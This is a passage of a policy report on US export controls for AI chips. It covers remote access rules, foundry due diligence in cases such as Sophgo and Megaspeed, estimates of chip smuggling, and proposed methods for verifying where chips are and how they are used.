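The rule may also cause problems for operators that relied on BIS's older advice. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of past data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Earlier in 2026, BIS had told genuine data center operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

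### What the threshold allows

At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take about five months to perform 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from training a frontier model in a single foreign data center without a license, but not from training a quite capable one.

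Birch could try to avoid the limit by renting 700 chips at each of three sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the three sites are unconnected, Birch stays under the limit at each one, but it would struggle to train one large model on all 2,100 chips because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. It could still easily run a finished model at all three sites, since each can answer different users' requests.

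The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond roughly this way, training models in China and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its analysis, *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The rule is less clear about how to count several small customers. BIS's introduction to it refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese tenants rent 100 H100s each, a cautious operator would count all 1,000 chips together and apply for a license.

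The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model within a day, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does both. An operator that relies on this exception has to know what its tenant is running, which most cloud providers try not to look at.

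Birch could also avoid section 744.24 by moving all its work to data centers in the United States, which the control does not cover.

### Five more countries

The rule's separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data center's customers are, and covers transfers within each country. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. US officials had already been worried about some of the five named countries. Baker Botts' *Post-Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy* describes reports of planned restrictions after a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand.

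Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption for US-headquartered companies depends on monthly filings. Under the exemption, Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian university needs one. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so Microsoft would still need a license to supply Birch with 2,000 H100s.

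BIS is pressuring governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. This resembles the proposals to certify states, except that BIS has not published any standard that a country could meet to end this scrutiny.

The commercial effects were quick. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's findings that Nvidia told its partners to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused related loans, and that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled by early December. Some of that business may return once BIS starts granting licenses.

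### How close this comes to a compliant user

| Rule | Who can receive or use the chips | Security and customer checks | Conditions on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center validated end user, 2024 | Approved operators outside D:5 countries | Security plans, customer lists, inspections | None specified |
| H200 policy, January 2026 | Recipients in China and Macau, case by case | Physical security, customer screening, list of certain remote users | Limits on sharing weights and on remote access to trained algorithms |
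| Section 744.24, November 2026 | Foreign data centers, with a license if they provide much computing power to D:5 or Macau companies | Checks on customers' ownership | None, though recommender systems are exempt |
| Five-country requirement, November 2026 | US-headquartered companies, or others with a license | Reports by suppliers | None |

All four rules define an acceptable user to some extent, but mostly by nationality and how well the user guards its hardware. Alder, the invented American laboratory whose contractors can copy its unreleased weights, could expand a data center in Malaysia without a license, while Birch's landlord needs one even if Birch protects its weights better than anyone else in the industry.

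Nationality is a reasonable test if the aim is to keep computing power from a rival's armed forces, because BIS cannot easily judge the intentions of every Chinese company. But the dangers BIS lists, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, also depend on who has the trained models, which spies can copy. A rule that ignores how American developers protect their models is therefore incomplete by BIS's own standards.

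BIS could go further without writing a new rule. It reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, so it could approve Birch's rental on condition that Birch secures its weights and reports any containment failure. The data center program's application form already covers security incidents and tenants' access, and BIS could add a few questions about how tenants protect and test their models. However, these conditions would apply only to companies that need a license or want advance approval, so they would not cover American developers' computing within the United States.

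An operator could also verify only some of the conditions itself. It can measure how many chips Birch uses and for how long, and see who logs in. The operator would have to ask Birch whether it tested a model before releasing it.

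## Why a foundry often cannot tell who will use its chips

A foundry knows far less than a data center operator about who uses its chips, and it can be wrong even about its own customer. It knows how many dies it has made, on which process, who ordered them and where it sent them, but it depends on other companies to tell it almost everything else.

### At the order

A foundry can vet the chip designer that places an order, but it can't easily see whether the designer is ordering for somebody else. TSMC had this problem with Sophgo, a Chinese designer of AI chips.

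Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, was a TSMC customer until US rules cut it off. TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei on September 15, 2020, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, later opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor made of several dies, and found that TSMC had made one of them. It released its findings on October 9, 2024.

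According to PhoneArena, TechInsights told TSMC about the die, and TSMC told the US Commerce Department. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the die proved to match a design it had been making for that company. TweakTown reports that TSMC learned of the die on October 23, but a source told Reuters at about that time that TSMC had alerted the US government about two weeks earlier. On either account, TSMC needed weeks at most to match the die, because it still had the design.

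Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and that it obeyed US export controls (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*). It also said it had submitted a detailed investigation report (heise online, *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*). Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei's processor. TSMC began an internal investigation (AleksandarK, *TSMC Cuts Off Chinese Firm For Reportedly Shipping to Sanctioned Huawei*).

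Representative Moolenaar wrote in an August 2026 letter, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that Huawei used Sophgo as a "front company" and obtained "millions of controlled Ascend logic dies" from TSMC. If he is right, Sophgo deceived TSMC, though TSMC may still have asked too few questions.

Checking Sophgo's name against the US restricted list would not have helped, because the company was not on it when it placed the orders. Sophgo designed AI chips and had ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, so TSMC would have expected it to want chips that do a lot of arithmetic. The quantity was probably the best clue. A designer that buys millions of advanced dies should have millions of products containing them, and TSMC could have asked to see those products, or bought some and opened them up as TechInsights did with Huawei's.

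PhoneArena reported that the US government responded by planning to blacklist Sophgo. In January 2025, BIS added 16 organizations to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore, and issued the foundry due diligence rule. But TSMC could not get back the dies it had already delivered. A year after the cutoff, TechInsights found TSMC-made dies in several samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The dies presumably came from stock Huawei had built up earlier.

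### In the design and the package

Even when a customer is honest, a foundry may not know how powerful a chip will be, because its contract may bar it from looking at the customer's design files. Customers have a good commercial reason to want such contracts. TSMC manufactures chips for companies that compete with one another, and none of them would want TSMC's engineers studying their designs.

Reading the file would only partly help. AI chips do most of their work in circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. For such a chip, roughly:

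TPP = 2 × number of multiply-add circuits × clock speed (in trillions of cycles per second) × bit length

A hypothetical die with 100,000 of these circuits working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 3,200 at one billion cycles per second, below the control threshold of 4,800. At 1.6 billion cycles per second, the same die has a TPP of 5,120, above the threshold. The foundry's engineers could estimate how fast the circuits can run, but the speed at which the designer sells the chip depends on its voltage, its cooling and settings that the designer can change after the die leaves the factory.

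A foundry also may not know how its dies will be packaged. Two of the slower dies in one package would have a combined TPP of 6,400, and a foundry that ships bare dies to a packaging company chosen by the customer doesn't see what else goes into the package. The transistor-count test covers the whole package, but if another company does the packaging, the foundry has to trust that company's count of the dies.

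The Sophgo case seems to have involved this gap as well. Moolenaar's letter links Huawei's supply to exports of unpackaged dies. TSMC could have tested every die before shipping without learning that it would end up in a Huawei processor, because nobody had assembled the processor yet.

### After the sale

The performance of a chip like the H100 is not in doubt, and TSMC knows Nvidia well, but TSMC often cannot tell who will use the chips after Nvidia sells them. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia sells few of its data center chips directly to their users and relies on a large network of distributors and other partners. Each partner may be wrong about who its own buyer is, and may not know who the final user will be.

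A criminal case in New York shows how badly a seller can misjudge its buyer. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. On December 8, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced an expanded indictment that also charges the chief executive of a Chinese electronics company. The servers allegedly diverted were worth more than $2.5 billion.

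Prosecutors allege that the defendants bought servers through a pass-through company that hid the real customers, and misled Super Micro about where the servers were going. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports an allegation that they sometimes set out dummy servers for inspectors after the real ones had left for China. One defendant is also accused of pressing Super Micro's compliance staff to hurry when they raised concerns. A former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October, a co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the other two defendants are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its controls.

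If the allegations are true, the server maker's own compliance department could not find out who its customer really was, even with on-site inspections. TSMC had no contract with that customer and no reason to know it existed.

Shipping servers through a third country can also hide their final destination from governments. In early 2025 Singapore's authorities, who had police powers, were investigating servers shipped from Singapore to Malaysia that probably contained Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said the authorities did not know "for certain" whether Malaysia was the final destination, and that he asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

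Public records also show smaller cases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into much larger contracts. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a large model, and no check at a foundry could pick them out from the millions of dies TSMC makes for Nvidia.

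### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a harder case because cloud companies legitimately need a lot of chips. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Thairath Online, citing customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, reported that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing around 136,000 chips. More than half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States did not allow into China.

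Nvidia counted Megaspeed's equipment at its data centers and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Roughly 50,000 chips were unaccounted for. Chips can be missing from a count for innocent reasons, such as being in a warehouse or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them were diverted.

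The US government had suspicions well before it acted on them. The US Department of Commerce and US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives this timeline:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
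- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company.
- The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, four months before Nvidia did. Nvidia says it acted voluntarily. Gioino reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and that BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Members of both parties in Congress want to know what the government told Nvidia and when.

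The most direct accusation so far is in the December indictment, which describes Megaspeed as a company that "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while helping to divert Nvidia technology. It alleges that the Chinese executive financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), the company said in November that its business was "legitimate and lawful" and that it had procedures for complying with US export controls.

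A foundry that wanted to know who uses Nvidia's chips would have to ask Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told congressional committees in early December that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang agreed that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. One committee's Republican majority reported that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had done. Nvidia's records may well contain these details, which a chief executive might not have at hand.

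C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a complex network of owners who may have ties to China. A foundry cannot trace ownership like this for every customer of its customers. It could, however, ask Nvidia to list its largest buyers. Megaspeed, a new company that had imported $4.6 billion of hardware, would have been near the top of any such list for Southeast Asia.

### How many chips go astray

In the most detailed estimate, Epoch AI puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

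The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

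The other method is based on the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors in 2024, estimated at 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, the median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Both methods depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught at similar rates. Some chips could also be counted twice in the list of cases. In April, Epoch AI treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate, but prosecutors now allege that the Super Micro scheme supplied Megaspeed and its customers.

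Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected from that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement is weaker support than it appears because ChinaTalk's number builds on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took much of its market method from CNAS.

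Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade often disagree, but this $3.2 billion gap is large, enough to buy about 100,000 H100s at around $31,000 each.

These estimates all cover finished chips diverted after a lawful sale, and none of Epoch AI's listed cases involves Sophgo. Sophgo may have been the bigger leak by number. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 physical chips, and the top of its range is about 1.1 million, while Moolenaar's letter refers to millions of dies. An Ascend 910B is considerably weaker than an H100, so the difference in computing power is smaller. Even so, the Sophgo case is a strong argument for making foundries check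 their direct customers carefully, since one bad customer can take more silicon than dozens of smuggling rings.

### At the data center

A record of every chip's location would not show who rents the chips. If a Malaysian data center rents 2,000 H100s to a local bank in March and to a Chinese AI developer in April, the chips stay in the same racks and no customs officer, distributor or foundry learns of the change. Section 744.24 now requires a license for large rentals to Chinese companies, but the data center operator still has to recognize which customers those are.

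Chinese developers probably get more computing power from rented chips than from smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), and attributes most of it to domestic chipmakers and to chips used remotely abroad. Epoch AI excludes rented chips from its smuggling figures. Senator Tim Scott, opening a hearing on chip exports on December 3, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

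The account holder isn't always the user. A tenant can rent capacity and pass it on to its own customers, as many small cloud companies do. The operator has then checked its customer but not the user, which is the same problem TSMC had with Sophgo.

### At the workload

A foundry that knows who will use its chips still can't be sure what they will be used for, because the user can switch the same chips between recommending videos, serving customers and training models. Suppose a company uses 4,000 H100s to run a customer service chatbot during the day and to train a model for ten hours every night. An inspector who visited every afternoon would see only the chatbot. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 5.7 × 10^22 operations a night, and in 70 nights they would reach the 4 × 10^24 that went into DeepSeek-R1.

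Training a model can also be hard to distinguish from serving it to customers. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model's reasoning, the model writes many answers, a program grades them, and the training software adjusts the model based on the grades. Writing the answers can take up much of the computing time, and from outside the chips look as if they are serving customers.

A statement of end use made when the chips are ordered therefore goes out of date quickly. The company with the chatbot could have truthfully told its supplier that the chips were for customer service, then decided two years later to train a model on them. Only whoever runs the software knows when the use changes, unless the chips or the data center report it, and methods for such reporting are still being developed.

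### What a foundry can be held to know

The knowledge is spread over the whole chain, and each fact has a party that is first in a position to learn it:

| Fact | First party able to know it |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process, die size, number of dies made | Foundry |
| Who ordered the dies and where they went first | Foundry |
| Who really controls the chip designer | Designer (the foundry can check records) |
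| Computing power of the finished chip | Designer or packaging company |
| Which company bought the servers | Server maker or distributor |
| Whether the servers are still there | Data center operator |
| Who is renting them | Data center operator |
| What they are running, and how the developer guards its models | AI developer |

A rule could fairly hold a foundry strictly responsible for the first two rows, since the facts are in its own records. For the third, it could also expect the foundry to make a real effort to look into a designer's owners, ask who buys its products, and compare the size of its orders with the size of its business. A well-prepared front company could still pass these checks, so the foundry's duty would have to be to check carefully, with a penalty for failing to do so.

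The foundry should also be able to trace a die back to the customer that ordered it. TSMC matched a die found in Huawei's processor to Sophgo's design within weeks of learning about the discovery. A rule could require every foundry to keep the records needed for such a match, report any match promptly and stop deliveries while it investigates.

A foundry can do no more than ask a chip designer who its customers are, and the designer should be responsible if the answer is false. It would be unreasonable to hold TSMC liable because a server went missing in Malaysia or a tenant started training a model at night. A foundry with that liability would probably protect itself by dropping every customer it couldn't vouch for. Nvidia would still get its chips made, but a small designer with an unusual product and few references would have trouble finding a foundry.

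## Ways to verify where chips are and what they do

A foundry can't track chips beyond its own customer, but it could rely on other people's checks if they were good enough. Most methods that researchers and lawmakers have proposed would establish where a chip is or who owns it. Finding out what a developer does with the chip is harder, and showing that the developer followed safety rules is harder still.

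### Registering each chip

A chip registry would naturally start at the foundry, which would record a serial number for each die. The packaging company would record which dies went into each finished chip, and each later seller would enter the new owner's name until somebody scrapped the chip.

Printed serial numbers are easy to copy, so a registry would work better with cryptographic keys. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 already contains secret keys that the manufacturer permanently fixes in the chip. A registry could list a matching public key for each chip. The chip would prove its identity by signing a random number with its secret key, and anyone could check the signature using the public key in the registry.

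A registry would also let a regulator check a chip designer's figures:

dies delivered = dies in registered chips + dies scrapped + dies in stock

Under such a rule, Sophgo would have had to account for every die it received from TSMC. A dishonest designer could still report good dies as scrap. If it received a million dies, scrapped 200,000 and reported scrapping 300,000, it could secretly sell 100,000 good dies. The foundry could catch this by comparing the reported scrap with its own test results.

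After the first sale, the registry depends on what owners report. If a data center sells its servers to a smuggler and doesn't report the sale, the registry will still list the data center as the owner of the chips.

### Checking a random sample

Inspectors don't have to count every chip to find out whether an owner still has them. If a fraction p of the chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n chips chosen at random, the chance that all n are there is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

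chance of finding at least one chip missing = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing and the inspector asks for 300, the chance that at least one of the 300 is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Checking 300 works about as well for a million chips as for 20,000, but 1 percent of a million is 10,000 chips. To be equally sure of noticing that 1,000 chips were missing from a fleet of a million, the inspector would need to check about 3,000.

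The formula holds only if the inspector picks serial numbers from the registry and then asks to see those chips, because an inspector who picks chips from the racks will never pick a missing one. Each choice must also be independent, but H100s often come in eight-chip servers that smugglers take whole. An inspector who checks every chip in 38 servers has seen 304 chips but made only 38 independent choices. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, the inspector has about a 32 percent chance of noticing.

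The inspector must also be able to recognize fake chips, since smugglers have allegedly used dummy servers. Having each selected chip sign a random number would solve this problem. Visits should come at short notice so that the owner doesn't have time to borrow chips from elsewhere.

Random checks can easily detect large losses. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, checking ten at random would have had a 99 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. The inspector would still have to find out whether that chip was in China or in a warehouse.

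### Timing a signal

Inspectors can visit only occasionally, but a chip with a network connection could show roughly where it is at any time. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to travel both ways:

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

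A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A cheat might use a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would allow for 1,500 km.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and Birch's landlord says its chips are in Malaysia. The Chinese coast is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer within 10 milliseconds rules out China. An answer after 40 milliseconds proves little, because the chip could be in China or in Malaysia on a congested network. The test can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, so investigators would have to follow up on slow answers.

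TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* quotes a former engineer, Tim Fist, as saying that the method can locate a chip to the country level. This will be harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need an answer in well under 2 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China.

Forwarding the message from Malaysia to a chip in China would not fool the server, because the detour would delay the reply. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have a small computer in Malaysia answer in the chip's place. The method also doesn't work for chips that their owners keep offline, as some do for security reasons.

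Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips across its data centers to protect them against theft, according to two sources in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which monitors chips across a customer's data centers and can indicate which country they are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Customers use it to watch their own chips, so it would need changes before it could catch a dishonest customer.

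The industry disputes whether location checks are ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, quotes the company as saying that software for verifying location is "technically feasible to develop". The group also reports working prototypes on H100s.

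Trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before any law requires it. The advocacy group calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can show that without deploying the technology worldwide. That criticism is reasonable, but prototypes are weak evidence of how many honest customers would fail the test or how well it would catch smugglers. Starting with a few large exporters would help answer both questions.

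### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the annual defense bill includes the act and two other chip export bills. A senior House Republican released that text on December 8, and the House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). As of December 9, the act was not yet law.

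The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would not necessarily require chips to send location signals. Its original version defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as something in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical measure. A July 2025 draft filed with the House Rules Committee added examples, including on-site audits and periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company.

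The version of the Chip Security Act that the committee approved in March lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, as long as it allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has diverted the chip (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A signed certification alone would be a poor choice, because a front company would sign it too.

Under the March version, the department would have a year to require a first mechanism for exported chips, up from 180 days in the original. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them if it chose to. Companies would have to report chips that failed the check and any evidence of tampering.

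Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to these deadlines and to the word "periodic" in the audit provision because an owner who can predict a visit can prepare for it. The criticism is fair, although the wording would still allow the department to require surprise visits.

The March version would also let the department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. Rehman thinks this should be mandatory, and it would be the most useful part of the act for a compliant-developer rule. Foundries might have to contribute because, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), companies involved in producing, selling or transferring advanced AI chips would have to provide information on request, even if they did not need a license.

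Like other export controls, the requirement to secure chips would not cover Alder's 150,000 H100s in Texas.

### What a chip can report about itself

A chip could also provide evidence about the software it is running. In remote attestation, the chip checks the digital signature on its firmware, its most basic software, at startup. It then uses its secret key to sign a report containing its identity, a digital fingerprint of the firmware, and a random number from whoever requested the report. The random number prevents the chip's owner from reusing an old report. The H100 can already do this, because cloud customers want proof that the machine they are renting is genuine and unaltered.

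Such a report proves that a real H100 is running approved firmware, but by itself it doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. A regulator could learn more by having the chip count its operations. The H100 has counters for operations, memory use, network traffic and power, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can access them through the firmware.

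One tougher design, by Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys or permanently disable the chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but nobody has published how much the monitoring would slow the chip down.

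### Licenses that run out

The same counters could enforce a license. A regulator would give each chip a signed allowance of operations, and the chip would subtract the operations it performed. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new one. In one proposal, the chip would slow to 1 percent of its normal performance. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed would use up an allowance of 10^21 operations in about a month.

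An expiring license would also affect the chips a developer already has, which a refusal to sell new chips would not. If Alder lost its compliant status, the regulator could stop renewing its licenses, and Alder's data centers would stop running within weeks, wherever they were. The regulator could also renew licenses for serving existing customers but not for training, if the chips could reliably distinguish the two.

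In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export license. He now plans a bill for early 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips, according to Newsroom America.

The hardware for this kind of verification is not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started now, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, older chips without the feature would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid it.

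### What cloud providers can see

Cloud providers can already tell regulators how many chips a customer used and for how long, because they bill by chip and by hour. They can also measure power use and network traffic. None of this requires reading the customer's data or code.

Suppose Birch rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days. At full speed, the chips could perform at most about 10^25 operations at 16 bits, or twice as many at 8 bits. The data center operator can therefore certify that Birch did not reach 10^26 operations on those machines, without knowing anything about Birch's model.

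Providers can also estimate whether a customer is training a model. Ansari reports that software trained on records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and memory traffic. But if most jobs are not training runs, many of the software's flags could be wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software classified 95 percent of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 training runs and 45 other jobs, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works against customers who disguise their training.

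Customer checks are meant to establish who is renting the chips. The provider verifies the customer's identity, owners and key staff, and asks what the customer plans to use the chips for. A 2023 executive order required US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The new defense bill may restore some pressure on providers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips.

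A customer can defeat both methods by spreading its work among providers. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a developer could in theory divide into 58 jobs of 10^22. Providers could add up each customer's chip-hours and alert the regulator as the total approached a threshold. This would detect work split among companies only if they shared their totals and could recognize the same customer under different names.

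Splitting a training run between distant sites is also becoming more practical. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether these techniques can work at that scale.

### How ready each method is

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated them on a four-point scale. Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" have working prototypes or products. Those rated "near-term" need engineering but no basic research, and those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The lowest rating is "speculative".

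| Method | Who must cooperate | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Foundries, chip designers and every later seller | Near-term |
| Physical inspection | Data center operators and host governments | Currently deployable |
| Location by signal delay | Chip designers and data center operators | Near-term in software; stronger hardware versions require R&D |
| Remote attestation | Chip designers and data center operators | Near-term with existing commercial features; requires R&D to resist determined attackers |
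| Counting operations on the chip | Chip designers | Requires R&D |
| Renewable operating licenses | Chip designers and the licensing authority | Requires R&D |
| Cloud usage records | Cloud providers | Currently deployable |
| Customer identity checks | Cloud providers, ideally sharing information | Near-term |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not new tests, and chose the more cautious source when sources disagreed. The rating for location software may already be too low, given the reported prototypes on H100s.

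The methods that are ready now mostly depend on an honest operator or a visiting inspector, and those that would work against an uncooperative owner are still years away. Ansari points out that governments can demand new chip features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may end before the features are developed.

### Back doors, privacy and trust

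Chip companies and their customers worry that criminals or foreign spies could exploit any mechanism that lets a government monitor or stop a chip. This risk is serious for operating licenses, because someone who stole the regulator's signing key could license smuggled chips, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down data centers that hospitals and banks depend on. Location checks are less dangerous because they only require the chip to respond to a query.

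The drafters of the Chip Security Act took some account of this. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that prohibited any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The draft also postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

Owners may also attack the security features themselves, since they have physical access to the chips and plenty of time. Researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in Intel's SGX, a similar system for protecting software on ordinary processors. Some proposed designs build part of the cryptography permanently into the silicon, so if someone broke it, the only remedy would be to replace the chips.

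Ansari replies that imperfect security is enough if it makes cheating cost more than complying and leaves traces when a government with a specialized laboratory breaks in. Even such a laboratory could not economically break into thousands of chips one by one. A flaw inserted during design, fabrication or packaging is a more serious danger because it would affect every chip in a production run. A compliant-foundry rule could help by letting inspectors cut open sample chips and compare them with the approved design.

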